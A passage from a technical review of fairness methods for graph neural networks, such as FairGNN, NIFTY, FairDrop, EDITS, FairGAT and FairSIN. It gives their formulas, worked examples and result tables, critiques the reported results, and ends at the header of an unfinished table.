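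## FairGNN and NIFTY: an adversary and a stability test in training

The penalties described so far measure the difference between groups with a fixed formula and require data on who belongs to which group. FairGNN, which Dai and Wang proposed alongside their comparison of GCNs and MLPs, instead trains one extra network to detect whatever difference remains and another to predict the group of people who haven't disclosed it. NIFTY, published in 2021, changes each person's recorded group and penalises the model if the person's representation changes, rather than comparing groups. Later papers often use both methods as baselines, though their original results have not held up in every setting.

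### Guessing the missing groups

Few people make all their personal information public. Dai and Wang cite a survey in which 14% of teenage Facebook users had a complete public profile. In their tests on the two Pokec graphs, they gave the model the region of only 200 of more than 66,000 users.

FairGNN therefore starts by training a GCN to estimate the sensitive attribute from a person's features and neighbours. Its estimates, written ŝ, fill in the attribute for everyone who has not disclosed it. The homophily that can widen group gaps also makes these estimates more accurate. In Pokec-z, nearly all friendships stay within a region, so a user's friends are strong evidence of the user's own region. The GCN's area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.80 there, compared with 0.69 for an MLP.

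The estimator and the label classifier are separate networks because a network trained to predict the group has to encode the group in its representations, which the classifier should avoid.

### The contest between classifier and adversary

The adversary f_A receives the classifier's final representation h of each person and outputs a probability that the person is in group 1. Training pulls the two networks in opposite directions on the quantity

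L_A = E[ log f_A(h) | ŝ = 1 ] + E[ log(1 − f_A(h)) | ŝ = 0 ]

where each E is an average over one estimated group. L_A is high when the adversary guesses well. The adversary's weights change to raise it, and the classifier's weights change to lower it.

Suppose a representation is either high or low, and is high for 80% of group 1 but 40% of group 0. The best possible adversary outputs 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4) = 0.67 for a high value and 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25 for a low one, which gives L_A = −1.21. If high values were equally common in both groups, the best output would always be 0.5, and L_A would be −log 4 ≈ −1.39.

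In general, against the best possible adversary, L_A equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two groups' distributions of h. This divergence is zero only when the distributions are identical, so the classifier minimizes L_A only when h carries no information about ŝ.

This equality holds between the estimated groups, whereas parity requires it between the true ones. Suppose 90% of the people whom the estimator puts in group 1 truly belong there, as do 30% of those it puts in group 0. If the true groups have positive rates of 50% and 30%, the estimated groups have rates of 48% and 36%. The true difference of 20 points shrinks to 12 because the errors multiply it by 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. They shrink every difference by the same factor, so a difference of zero between the estimated groups means zero between the true groups. The prediction is computed from h alone, so the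 soft gap and the hard gap are then both zero, whatever the cut-off. Dai and Wang prove this on the conditions that the estimator is better than random and that ŝ is independent of h among people who truly belong to the same group.

The independence condition is doubtful. Dai and Wang justify it by noting that the estimator and the classifier share no parameters, but both networks use the same features and edges. Someone from region A whose friends mostly live in region B is likely to get the wrong estimate and to have a representation that resembles region B's. The errors then depend on h, so the argument for ignoring them no longer holds exactly. The shrinking factor also matters whenever training stops before reaching the minimum. In the example, a remaining gap of 3 points between the estimated groups would be 5 points between the real ones.

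### Why training can be unstable

Alternating gradient steps may not reach the end point that the proof describes. If group 1 has higher values in some coordinate, the adversary learns to use the difference, and the classifier responds by lowering those values. If it lowers them too far, the adversary has to learn the opposite rule. An adversary that is too accurate also gives the classifier little gradient. When it gives a member of group 1 a probability of 0.99, the slope of log f_A with respect to its score is only 0.01, compared with 0.5 when it is guessing. The gradient is therefore small when the groups' representations are easiest to tell apart. *Debiasing Graph Representation Learning based on Information Bottleneck* (2024) names unstable convergence and vanishing gradients as the main weaknesses of adversarial fairness methods and says they can make such methods counter-productive.

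FairGNN's adversary is also much weaker than the one in the proof because it is a linear classifier. A linear adversary can do no better than guess once the two groups' average representations are equal, even if the distributions around those averages differ. In the earlier example, with scores of 2 and 2 in one group and 6 and −2 in the other, it would detect no difference between the groups, although their average probabilities are 0.88 and 0.56.

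The covariance term helps with both problems. It is the absolute covariance between ŝ and the predicted probability, so it acts on the output directly and gives the classifier a usable gradient even when the adversary doesn't. In the example it would detect the difference between 0.88 and 0.56. The full objective is

min over classifier and estimator, max over adversary: L_C + L_E + α·L_R + β·L_A

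where L_C and L_E are the cross-entropies of the classifier and the estimator, and L_R is the covariance term. Dai and Wang print the last term with a minus sign, which is correct if L_A stands for the adversary's cross-entropy loss, the negative of the expression above. To steady training further, they train the estimator alone first, and they give the adversary the estimator's probabilities as targets instead of yes-or-no guesses.

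The weights are hard to balance. On Pokec-z, raising the adversary's weight first narrowed the gap and then widened it. After this test, Dai and Wang recommend 0.001 to 0.01 for the adversary and 5 to 20 for the covariance, but they used 0.1 and 2 for the same GAT-based model in their main results.

### What FairGNN achieved in its own tests

The table shows Dai and Wang's results for an ordinary GNN and for FairGNN built on it, in percent and percentage points, averaged over five runs.

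| Dataset | Backbone | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | GCN | 70.2 → 70.0 | 9.9 → 0.9 | 9.1 → 1.7 |
| Pokec-z | GAT | 70.4 → 70.1 | 9.1 → 0.5 | 8.4 → 0.8 |
| Pokec-n | GCN | 70.5 → 70.1 | 9.6 → 0.8 | 12.8 → 1.1 |
| Pokec-n | GAT | 70.3 → 70.0 | 9.4 → 0.6 | 12.0 → 0.8 |
| NBA | GCN | 71.2 → 71.1 | 7.9 → 1.0 | 17.8 → 1.2 |
| NBA | GAT | 71.9 → 71.5 | 10.2 → 0.7 | 15.9 → 0.7 |

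The gaps almost vanish, and accuracy falls by at most 0.4 points. Applying an adversary to the output of a model without the graph also gave a fairly small gap of 1.9 on Pokec-z, but accuracy was 65.2%. When Dai and Wang removed either the adversary or the covariance term from FairGNN, the gap was smaller than an ordinary GNN's but much larger than with both in place.

The FairGNN paper then varied the number of users with a known region on Pokec-z from 200 to 3,000. The GAT version of FairGNN had about the same small fairness gap throughout. Without the estimator, the gap was large when few users' regions were known and shrank only when far more were known.

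The conditions were favourable, though, because Dai and Wang picked the 200 users at random and friends on this graph nearly always share the attribute. On Bail, where only 52% of edges join defendants of the same race, the neighbours would give an estimator almost no help. The method also assumes that disclosed attributes are correct. Dai and Wang acknowledge that this may not hold on social media, where some people enter a random answer for privacy.

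Other researchers have had mixed results with FairGNN. Wang and colleagues, who disclosed the group membership of 60% of training nodes, found that it roughly halved the GCN's gap on both Pokec graphs and cut it from 6.3 to 3.6 points on NBA. On Credit, FairGNN had a gap of 12.3 points, compared with the GCN's 11.7, and its accuracy was 68.7%, compared with 78.1%. Wo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing*, ran FairGNN on Pokec-n with GIN, a GNN that sums neighbours' values instead of averaging them, and the gap was 3.8 points, compared with 3.7 without FairGNN.

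### NIFTY: penalising any change under a flip

Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik introduced NIFTY in *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning*. They start from counterfactual fairness, the idea that a decision about someone is fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to the other group. For a GNN, they require that a node's representation stay the same when only its binary sensitive attribute changes. They treat this as a special case of stability, which requires that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output.

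During training, NIFTY makes altered copies of the graph in three ways:

- it flips the sensitive attribute;
- it adds random noise to each other feature with probability 0.1;
- it drops each edge with probability 0.001.

The last of these is a very small change. A client in Credit with the average 96 edges has about a 9% chance of losing any of them.

The GNN computes a representation z for each node in the original graph and z̃ for the same node in an altered copy. The similarity loss is

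L_s = average over nodes of ½ [ D(t(z), z̃) + D(t(z̃), z) ]

D is the cosine distance, which is zero when two vectors point in the same direction. The small network t maps one version's representation onto the other's. In each term, training treats D's second argument as a constant, which helps keep the network from giving every node the same representation. The total loss is (1 − λ) times the cross-entropy plus λ times L_s, with λ = 0.6 in the experiments.

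NIFTY also limits the weights. In each layer, one matrix multiplies a node's own representation, and NIFTY divides that matrix by its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Agarwal and colleagues prove that flipping the sensitive attribute can move the final representation by at most the product of these norms over the layers, which is 1 after the division. Flipping a 0/1 attribute changes the input by exactly 1, so the network can't amplify the change, though a change of that size can still reverse a decision.

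The proof assumes that the neighbours' representations are the same before and after the flip. This holds if only one person's attribute changes and the GNN has one layer, as in the NIFTY experiments. It doesn't hold if everyone's attribute changes at once, which is how Dong and colleagues describe NIFTY's copies. The neighbours' representations then change too, and the limit does not apply to the weights on neighbours.

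### Insensitive to a flip, unequal between groups

A model can pass the flip test perfectly and still favour one group. In the earlier example of ten averaged values, the classifier never uses the group, so changing anyone's recorded group changes no prediction. The hard gap is still 66 points because the feature and the neighbours both reflect the group. Similarly, a bank that deletes the race column but keeps postcodes can still favour one race, because postcodes often reflect race.

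A model can also close the gap but fail the flip test. Subtracting each group's average from its members' scores would close the gap in that example, but each person's prediction would then depend on the recorded group.

Agarwal and colleagues define a representation as fair if it stays the same when a node's group is flipped, but one of their proofs treats such a representation as statistically independent of the group. Independence is a much stronger property and would imply parity.

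The NIFTY paper's measurements show that stability under a flip of the sensitive attribute and group parity do not always go together. For each GNN, the table gives the share of test nodes whose predicted label changes under a flip, the parity gap and the AUC, first without NIFTY and then with it. GraphSAGE and the jumping knowledge network (JK) are two other GNN designs.

| Dataset | GNN | Changed by a flip (%) | Parity gap | AUC (%) |
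|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | GCN | 21.4 → 1.1 | 41.9 → 15.1 | 74.0 → 70.3 |
| Bail | GCN | 9.0 → 0.8 | 8.5 → 3.2 | 86.5 → 81.4 |
| Bail | GraphSAGE | 6.4 → 0.5 | 1.8 → 6.4 | 91.3 → 92.4 |
| Credit | GCN | 2.0 → 0.6 | 10.8 → 12.4 | 73.0 → 71.9 |
| Credit | JK | 6.0 → 0.02 | 12.7 → 11.8 | 73.8 → 72.1 |

On Credit, flipping a client's age group changes the NIFTY-trained JK model's prediction for about one client in 5,000, but the two age groups' positive rates still differ by nearly 12 percentage points. On Bail, NIFTY made GraphSAGE less sensitive to flips of the sensitive attribute, but the gap between the groups' positive rates more than tripled, an increase well beyond the variation between runs.

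Still, NIFTY narrowed the parity gap in 13 of 15 cases across five GNNs and three datasets, probably because some models were using the sensitive attribute itself and NIFTY removes that part of the gap. The results on the German dataset fit this explanation. The plain GCN changed its prediction for one client in five there when the attribute was flipped, and its parity gap fell more than on the other two datasets.

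NIFTY lowered the AUC on Bail by 5 points with a GCN and by nearly 10 with Infomax, another GNN, although Agarwal and colleagues report that it preserves predictive performance. In an ablation on that dataset, the weight limit accounted for most of the GCN's drop. With the similarity loss alone, the AUC was 84.8, flips changed 1.6% of predictions and the gap was 4.3 points. With the weight limit alone, the AUC was 80.0, and both fairness measures were worse.

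### More realistic counterfactuals

Soon after, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Fair Node Representations with Graph Counterfactual Fairness*, argued that flipping only a person's sensitive attribute misses most of the ways in which a group affects a prediction. In their example, an applicant's race influences where they live and whom they know, and the race of those contacts can also influence the loan decision. Their method, GEAR, trains a generative model to predict how a person's features and edges would change if their own attribute or their neighbours' attributes changed, and then penalises differences between the resulting representations. To limit computation, it works on a small subgraph around each person.

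GEAR comes closer to answering the question NIFTY was meant to answer, but its answer depends on how accurate its generative model is, and nobody can observe the counterfactual person to check it. Wo and colleagues object that counterfactuals made by flipping the sensitive attribute or by generation may correspond to no real person, so they use real users instead. When an edge joins two users from the same group, they replace the neighbour with a user from the other group who has similar features. On Pokec-n, this raised the average number of neighbours in the other region from 0.7 to 8.1, out of 16.5 in total.

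FairGNN keeps an adversary in the final training stage. With a GCN backbone, it cut the fairness gap from 3.8 to 0.7 points and raised accuracy from 68.6% to 69.1%. In the same test, NIFTY reduced the gap to 1.2 points, but with a GIN backbone the gap was 3.8 points with NIFTY and 3.7 without it.

### When people choose whether to disclose

FairGNN treats the people whose sensitive attributes are known as a random sample. Wang and colleagues point out that this doesn't allow for people from advantaged groups disclosing more readily, as they may, while others hold back for fear of discrimination. Their method, FairGLite, has no adversary and instead gives people less weight in the penalty when its encoder is unsure of their group. If a predicted group has two people, and the encoder is 95% sure about one and 55% sure about the other, their weights are 0.63 and 0.37.

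The encoder's confidence is a limited safeguard against selective disclosure, because if the people who disclose their group are unusual members of it, the encoder can be confident and wrong about the others. The experiments don't test this case, because Wang and colleagues chose at random whose group to hide. Their theorem, a bound on the parity gap much like that of Kariotakis and Konar, covers only the true groups and doesn't account for people whom the encoder assigns to the wrong one.

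FairGLite uses group labels for 60% of the training and validation data, far more than FairGNN used. It is unclear how much the extra labels help. FairGKD uses no group labels and trains a model to imitate teacher models trained on only the features or only the graph. In tests by Wang and colleagues, its parity gap was 3.8 points on Credit and 2.9 on Pokec-z, against 3.5 and 3.1 for FairGLite. These differences are well within the variation between runs.

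### Training without any group data

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Fair*, go further and assume that nobody's group is available in training, validation or testing. They also avoid guessing it, because wrong guesses can make a fairness penalty ineffective or harmful. *Towards Fair Graph Neural Networks via Graph Counterfactual without Sensitive Attributes* (2024) introduced Fairwos, which does guess, generating pseudo-sensitive attributes and using them to find counterfactuals. When Zhu and colleagues ran Fairwos with a GCN, it widened the gap on Pokec-z from 8.2 to 8.7 points.

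Grad2Fair relies on the nodes that a model misclassifies. In seven synthetic graphs with increasing bias, Zhu and colleagues found that the difference between the groups' average gradients on these nodes grew with the parity gap, with a correlation of 0.93. A plausible explanation is that a model leaning towards group A mostly makes false approvals in A and false rejections in B, and these errors have gradients of opposite sign. The two groups' gradients barely overlapped on the German dataset but overlapped completely on Pokec-z, so they don't always distinguish the groups.

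The method has two stages. To strengthen the signal, it trains a GNN normally for 50 or 100 epochs and then continues on only the half of the training nodes about which the model is most confident. This pushes the model towards the easiest patterns, which tend to fit the majority. It then measures how steeply each misclassified node's loss changes with that node's input features, and rescales these values to run from 0 to 1. A new model trains on all the nodes with the weights

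w = 1 + λ · (rescaled steepness) for misclassified nodes, and w = 1 for the rest

With λ = 10, the misclassified node with the steepest loss counts eleven times as much as a correctly classified one. The extra weight is meant to fall mainly on the minority.

The table shows accuracy and the parity gap for the ordinary GNN and then for Grad2Fair.

| Dataset | Backbone | Accuracy | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
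| Credit | GCN | 73.8 → 75.0 | 11.9 → 4.7 |
| Credit | GIN | 74.6 → 74.8 | 11.3 → 4.9 |
| Pokec-n | GCN | 68.6 → 67.2 | 2.8 → 0.9 |
| Pokec-z | GIN | 68.3 → 66.7 | 3.6 → 1.6 |

These reductions are large for a method that never uses the groups, but the Credit result with a GCN is unreliable because the standard deviation of the gap over five runs is 4.6 points, about as large as the gap itself. Accuracy and F1 also rose towards the values a model would get by labelling every client positive, so part of the improvement may come from approving more people in both groups.

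Zhu and colleagues prove that the second stage shrinks the difference in average loss between the majority and the minority, provided that the minority's nodes receive the larger weights. This does not guarantee a smaller difference in approval rates, because a model with no errors can still have a parity gap, as in the earlier bank example. Upweighting mistakes can remove the part of a gap that comes from errors, but has no direct effect on the part that comes from the labels.

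Their ablation also undercuts the claim that the method needs no group data. Removing the amplification stage improved fairness in most cases, and also accuracy on Credit, so the published results for Credit and Pokec-n come from runs without it. Someone without group data could not have measured the fairness gap and would not have known to remove the stage.

The baselines in the Grad2Fair paper also conflict with those of Wang and colleagues. FairGKD cut the GCN's gap on Credit from 11.7 to 3.8 points in their tests but only from 11.9 to 11.8 here, even though four people helped develop both methods.

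Zhu and colleagues propose GradDist for checking a model for bias without group data. It is the distance between the two highest peaks in the distribution of gradients, divided by the distribution's range. Its correlation with the amount of bias built into three families of synthetic graphs was between 0.87 and 0.90. It works only for two groups, and only when the groups form separate peaks, which they did not on Pokec-z.

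## FairDrop, EDITS and FairGAT: removing or reweighting edges

A fairness penalty leaves the graph as it is, but other methods change which neighbours a node learns from or how much influence each one has. FairDrop hides some edges during training, and EDITS modifies the graph before training starts. FairGAT and FairSIN keep all the edges but give neighbours from the other group more influence.

### FairDrop's rule

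Edge dropout is a common guard against overfitting. In every round of training, the model sees a copy of the graph from which some edges have gone at random. Spinelli, Scardapane and colleagues (2021), in *FairDrop*, made the deletion lopsided, so that edges within a group disappear more often than edges between groups. For an edge between nodes i and j, let m be 1 if the two nodes belong to different groups and 0 if they belong to the same one. The rule then draws

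r = m with probability ½ + δ, and r = 1 − m with probability ½ − δ

and keeps the edge for that round if r is 1. The draw is called randomised response and comes from survey research, where people answer a sensitive question truthfully only with a certain probability, so that no single answer gives anyone away. In FairDrop it means that a mixed edge survives with probability ½ + δ and a same-group edge with probability ½ − δ. The one parameter, δ, runs from 0 to ½.

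Take a graph with ten edges, eight within a group and two between groups. The table shows how many edges survive on average.

| δ | Same-group edges kept (of 8) | Mixed edges kept (of 2) | Same-group share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1.5 | 57% |
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0% |

At δ = 0 the rule is ordinary dropout, which removes half the edges and ignores groups. At δ = ½ it always removes every same-group edge and keeps every mixed one. For values in between, each training round draws a new random copy of the graph, so over a few hundred rounds the model trains on nearly all the edges.

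Same-group and cross-group edges balance when δ equals the same-group share h minus one half, which is 0.3 here. Balancing them leaves only a fraction 2h(1 − h) of the original edges, or 32% in this graph. On Pokec-z, where about 95% of edges stay within a region, it would leave fewer than one edge in ten.

FairDrop changes only the graph used in training. If the model predicts from the full graph, as is usual with dropout, each node still averages the original mix of neighbours, so the method can help only through the weights learned in training.

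### The parity gap for predicted links

Spinelli and colleagues tested FairDrop mainly on link prediction, which means predicting whether two nodes share an edge. Social networks use it to suggest friends. The model computes a representation for each node and scores a pair of nodes by how well their representations match.

Here each prediction concerns two people, so the parity gap has to compare pairs. The usual version compares pairs within a group against pairs between groups:

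ΔDP = | P(ŷ = 1 | same group) − P(ŷ = 1 | different groups) |

where ŷ = 1 means that the model predicts an edge. *Promoting Fairness in Link Prediction with Graph Enhancement* (2024) calls the underlying requirement dyadic fairness: the prediction must not depend on whether the two nodes share the sensitive attribute. The concern is that a site which mostly suggests friends from a user's own group will deepen the separation that already exists.

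A perfectly accurate link predictor can have a large gap between its acceptance rates for same-group pairs and mixed pairs, which join nodes from different groups. Suppose a test contains 100 real edges, 80 of them within a group, and 100 unlinked pairs, 20 of them within a group. The perfect predictor accepts 80 of the 100 same-group pairs and 20 of the 100 mixed pairs, a gap of 60 points. Closing the gap would require rejecting real same-group links or predicting mixed links that don't exist.

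FairAdj, from 2021, trains directly to reduce this gap. It adds a penalty on the dyadic gap to a variational graph autoencoder, a network that encodes each node and then reconstructs the edges from the codes. According to *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* (2026), training alternates between T₁ epochs on link prediction and T₂ epochs on fairness. The fairness epochs update the weights in the normalised adjacency matrix but keep the graph's structure. The bounds in *FairProp* extend an analysis of representations from the paper that introduced FairAdj.

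The table shows Spinelli and colleagues' results on two citation networks, averaged over ten runs, with δ = 0.25 for FairDrop. The sensitive attribute is each paper's subject.

| Method | Cora AUC | Cora gap | Citeseer AUC | Citeseer gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 88.0 | 53.5 | 86.7 | 42.6 |
| GCN, ordinary edge dropout | 90.1 | 56.4 | 88.0 | 44.9 |
| GCN, FairDrop | 90.1 | 52.9 | 88.4 | 42.6 |
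| FairAdj, T₂ = 5 | 83.0 | 40.7 | 86.7 | 39.2 |
| FairAdj, T₂ = 20 | 79.0 | 32.3 | 82.5 | 31.0 |

FairDrop barely changes the gap of a plain GCN, whereas ordinary dropout widens it by 2 to 3 points. Both kinds of dropout raise AUC on Cora. With a GAT, FairDrop narrows the gap more on Cora, from 54.9 to 48.9, but has no effect on Citeseer. FairAdj cuts the gap much further, but at its stronger setting it loses 9 points of AUC on Cora. It is also slower, taking 16 or 41 seconds to train on Cora compared with 2 for FairDrop, and it ran out of memory on Credit and both Pokec graphs in the tests in *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier* (2025).

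Citation networks are a poor test of harm, since a paper's subject is a legitimate reason to cite it. In a second experiment, Spinelli and colleagues used a Facebook graph of 4,039 people, with gender as the sensitive attribute, and trained classifiers to recover a person's gender from representations learned with FairDrop. A neural network scored 49.9%, no better than chance, against 58.9% for FairWalk, an earlier method that steers random walks towards underrepresented groups. But when the network received the representations of two linked people together, it recovered their genders 99% of the time. Each person has many friends and so appears in many pairs, which may let the classifier recognise individuals it saw in training. Even so, the first result should not be taken as proof that the representations contain no information about gender.

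Franco, D'Amato and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to node classification in *Fair graph representation learning*. They added biased edge dropout to NIFTY to balance same-group and mixed edges, and combined it with a learned transformation of the features.

### Adding edges one at a time

Deleting edges can't help someone whose neighbours all belong to one group, because it only leaves that person with fewer neighbours. Loveland, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *FairEdit*, give the example of redlining, the practice of refusing services to certain neighbourhoods, which kept people of different races from forming ties. They therefore add missing edges as well as deleting surplus ones.

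Loveland and colleagues' simplest algorithm tries every possible edge change. After a training step, it takes each pair of nodes, adds an edge if there is none or removes the existing one, and measures how many predictions would change if the sensitive attribute flipped. It then makes the change that scores best, and repeats this for ten edits. The German graph, with 1,000 nodes, has about a million ordered pairs to try for each edit. The Credit graph has 900 million, and they could not run the algorithm on it.

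FairEdit approximates this search with gradients. It proposes a random batch of edits, adding mixed edges and removing same-group edges with separate probabilities, and computes the model's predictions on the original and edited graphs. The gradient of the difference between the two sets of predictions measures each proposed edge's influence. FairEdit applies the edit with the largest gradient, ignoring its sign, so it doesn't check that the edit narrows a gap.

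With a GCN, FairEdit reduced the parity gap from 9.9 to 7.8 points on Bail and from 13.7 to 12.2 on Credit, but increased it from 40.6 to 44.8 on German. Flip-test results improved on all three datasets. On German, for example, the share of predictions that changed fell from 14.8% to 5.2%. FairEdit therefore shows the same split between flip stability and parity as NIFTY. Ten edits are also very few for a graph of 21,742 edges, and the paper gives no variation between runs, so training noise may explain some of the differences. The exhaustive search appears to cut the GCN's gap on Bail to 0.4 points, but this looks like a copying error because all five numbers in that row match the GraphSAGE row to within 0.001.

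Loveland and colleagues also re-ran FairGNN and NIFTY with the published settings and could not reproduce the published results.

### EDITS: repairing the data before training

Penalties and dropout affect only the model being trained. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2021) designed *EDITS* to produce a debiased dataset that any GNN could use, so they needed a measure of bias that doesn't depend on a model's predictions.

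EDITS began with two artificial networks of 500 men and 500 women. In the first, men and women had different feature values but linked at random, and averaging over neighbours brought the two distributions closer. In the second, the feature values had the same distribution for both sexes, but the men with the highest values formed one community and the women with the lowest formed another. Averaging kept these communities at the extremes and pulled everyone else towards the middle, so men ended up with higher values than women. Averaging can therefore create a group difference as well as widen one.

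EDITS measures each source separately. Attribute bias is the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two groups' values of a feature, averaged over all features. Structural bias is the same quantity after the features have spread through the graph. The spreading uses the matrix

M = β₁P + β₂P² + … + β_H P^H, with P = αÂ + (1 − α)I

where Â is here the normalised adjacency matrix without self-loops, I keeps part of each node's own value, and the weights β usually shrink with distance. Dong and colleagues set α to 0.5.

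Suppose the values in group A are 0.9 and 0.7 and those in group B are 0.3 and 0.1. The attribute bias is 0.6, because each value in A has to move by 0.6 to match one in B. With H = 1, β₁ = 1 and one edge inside each group, spreading gives both members of A 0.8 and both members of B 0.2, so the structural bias is also 0.6. If the edges instead join 0.9 to 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.1 and the features stay the same, each group ends up with the values 0.6 and 0.4, and the structural bias is zero.

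EDITS then learns a weight between 0 and 1 for every feature and a new adjacency matrix, which starts as the original and can take fractional values during the optimisation. It adjusts both to reduce the Wasserstein distance between the groups, which a small network estimates for the original features and each spreading step together. Extra terms keep both close to the originals and favour few features and few edges.

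Finally, EDITS sets the smallest feature weights to zero and converts the adjacency matrix back into a list of edges. If the largest increase in any entry is 0.4 and the threshold r is one half, EDITS adds every missing edge whose entry rose by more than 0.2. It removes edges by applying the same rule to decreases.

When EDITS halves a feature, it also halves that feature's Wasserstein distance, which improves the objective. But a GNN trained on the result can double the weight it gives that feature and recover the same information, so EDITS permanently removes only the features it sets to zero.

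The table shows both bias measures, in thousandths, followed by the AUC and parity gap of a GCN. Each cell gives the value for the original data and then for the EDITS version. UCSD34 is a Facebook network from a Californian university, with gender as the sensitive attribute.

| Dataset | Attribute bias | Structural bias | AUC | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 0.43 → 0.33 | 0.83 → 0.75 | 67.8 → 67.4 | 5.7 → 2.7 |
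| Pokec-n | 0.54 → 0.42 | 1.03 → 0.89 | 63.2 → 61.8 | 3.4 → 0.9 |
| UCSD34 | 0.53 → 0.48 | 0.68 → 0.63 | 63.3 → 62.4 | 1.3 → 0.3 |
| German | 6.33 → 2.38 | 10.4 → 3.54 | 74.5 → 71.0 | 43.1 → 2.0 |
| Credit | 2.46 → 0.56 | 4.45 → 2.36 | 73.6 → 70.2 | 12.9 → 9.1 |
| Bail | 0.95 → 0.39 | 1.10 → 0.52 | 86.9 → 86.0 | 7.9 → 5.4 |

EDITS narrows the gap on every dataset, and also with two other GNNs, although Dong and colleagues tuned it only on its own bias measures and never on a model's output. This is good evidence that the measures capture something relevant, but they don't reliably predict how much a gap will shrink. On Credit, attribute bias fell by 77% and the gap by less than a third, while on Pokec-z a 10% fall in structural bias came with a halving of the gap. On German, the F1 score after EDITS is 82.4, almost the same as the 82.35 from labelling every client a good risk, so much of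 the narrowing there may come from approving nearly everyone.

Dong and colleagues tested the two halves of EDITS separately on German, Credit and the two artificial networks. Editing only the edges narrowed the parity gap more than editing only the features. Editing the edges also takes more computing resources, because the new matrix has an entry for every pair of nodes.

### FairGAT: fixing the other group's share of attention

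A GAT's learned attention weights add up to 1 around each node. In *FairGAT*, Kose and Shen (2023) studied how the total weight on neighbours from the other group affects the distance between the groups' averages.

Suppose that a share R₁ of group 1 has at least one neighbour in group 0, and that each of these people gives such neighbours a total weight of a. Let c₁ and c₀ be the groups' average values before the layer. On average, people with mixed neighbours move to a·c₀ + (1 − a)·c₁, and the rest of group 1 stays at c₁. The new average of group 1 is therefore c₁ + R₁a(c₀ − c₁). Doing the same for group 0 and subtracting shows that the layer multiplies the distance between the averages by

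| 1 − (R₀ + R₁)·a |

If everyone has neighbours from both groups and a = 0.2, the factor is 0.6, the same as for plain averaging when eight in ten of the values come from a node's own group. At a = ½ it is zero. The paper's theorem uses this factor in an upper bound on the difference in representations, with further terms for the layer's weights and for how far individuals differ from their group's average.

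FairGAT sets a to 1/(R₀ + R₁), which makes the factor zero, unless that value exceeds a cap. Kose and Shen chose the cap from 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 by tuning. Without a cap, a node might ignore its own group altogether and lose accuracy. Within each group of neighbours, the GAT still learns which neighbours matter most. If a node has four neighbours from its own group and one from the other, all with equal learned scores, an ordinary GAT gives each a weight of 0.2. With a = ½, FairGAT gives the neighbour from the other group 0.5 and each of the others 0.125. FairGAT also divides each layer's weight matrix by its spectral norm, as NIFTY does for some of its weights, and can shrink the representations by a constant factor.

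The table compares an ordinary GAT with FairGAT over five random splits.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 66.3 → 66.3 | 3.6 → 2.6 | 4.3 → 1.6 |
| Pokec-n | 67.5 → 67.8 | 2.3 → 0.7 | 3.6 → 1.2 |
| Bail | 95.6 → 94.9 | 8.1 → 7.4 | 2.1 → 1.0 |

Accuracy hardly changes, and a training epoch takes only about 3% longer than for a GAT. The parity gains are modest. On Pokec-n, the ordinary GAT's parity gap varies by 2.8 points between splits, which is more than the gap itself.

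The formula helps explain why. Kose and Shen used a smaller version of Pokec-z, with 7,659 users and only 1,140 edges between regions. Each of those edges touches one person in each region, so at most 41% of the smaller region and 24% of the larger one can have a neighbour on the other side. Even with a = 0.75, the factor can't drop below 0.52. On Bail, by contrast, almost half of the edges are already mixed, so an equal share of attention is close to what plain averaging gives, and the remaining gap must come from elsewhere.

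On Pokec-z, removing FairGAT's fair attention step raised the parity gap from 2.6 points to 5.6, which is higher than the ordinary GAT's. Removing the spectral normalisation instead lowered the gap to 2.1.

### What a deleted edge takes with it

The main objection to removing edges is that the edges that reveal group membership also carry useful information. A user's friends on Pokec reveal the user's region, but they also help predict the user's working field. In the first comparison by Dai and Wang, using the edges raised accuracy by about 5 points. *FairSIN* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, AAAI 2024) reports that the average user of Pokec-z has 19 neighbours, of whom 0.9 live in the other region. If FairDrop balanced the two kinds, it would leave fewer than two neighbours per user in each round. Even if this improved fairness, the average of two people's data is much noisier than the average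 of nineteen.

Yang and colleagues support the objection with a chart in which methods that drop edges or mask features gain fairness but lose accuracy on the Pokec graphs. But their example of edge dropping is NIFTY, which in its own experiments dropped each edge with a probability of only one in a thousand, so its accuracy is weak evidence about the effect of deleting edges. Kose and Shen's tests of EDITS provide better evidence. With a GAT, EDITS lowered accuracy from 95.6% to 88.5% on Bail, from 67.5% to 63.5% on Pokec-n and from 66.3% to 63.9% on Pokec-z. However, EDITS removes features as well as edges, so even these results don't isolate the effect of removing edges.

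FairSIN keeps every edge and adds more information from neighbours in the other group. The simplest version gives each mixed edge a weight of 1 + δ, where δ is a strength unrelated to FairDrop's δ. For a node with eight same-group neighbours and two mixed ones, δ = 3 makes the two groups' total weights equal. On Pokec-z, the average user has fewer than one mixed neighbour and would need a weight of about 20 on it to balance the totals. Users with no mixed neighbours would gain nothing.

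A more general version therefore works on the features. For every node that has mixed neighbours, FairSIN computes the average of those neighbours' features. It trains an MLP to predict this average from the node's own features, then applies the MLP to all nodes, including those without mixed neighbours, and sets

new features = own features + δ · predicted features of mixed neighbours

before any message passing. Suppose the averages of the two groups are +0.5 and −0.5, and the predicted neighbours look on average like the other group. The new average of the first group is 0.5 − 0.5δ and that of the second is −0.5 + 0.5δ. At δ = 1 the groups coincide, and beyond that they swap places.

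Yang and colleagues describe the added features as extra non-sensitive information. But the MLP computes them from the node's own features alone, so they cannot contain more information about the person than those features do. The MLP does add a pattern learned from other people's edges, which may make the features easier for the GNN to use.

The full method repeats the addition at every layer and trains an adversary to predict each node's group, much as FairGNN does. The table gives accuracy and the parity gap with a GCN, averaged over five runs.

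| Version | Bail | Pokec-n | Pokec-z |
|---|---|---|---|
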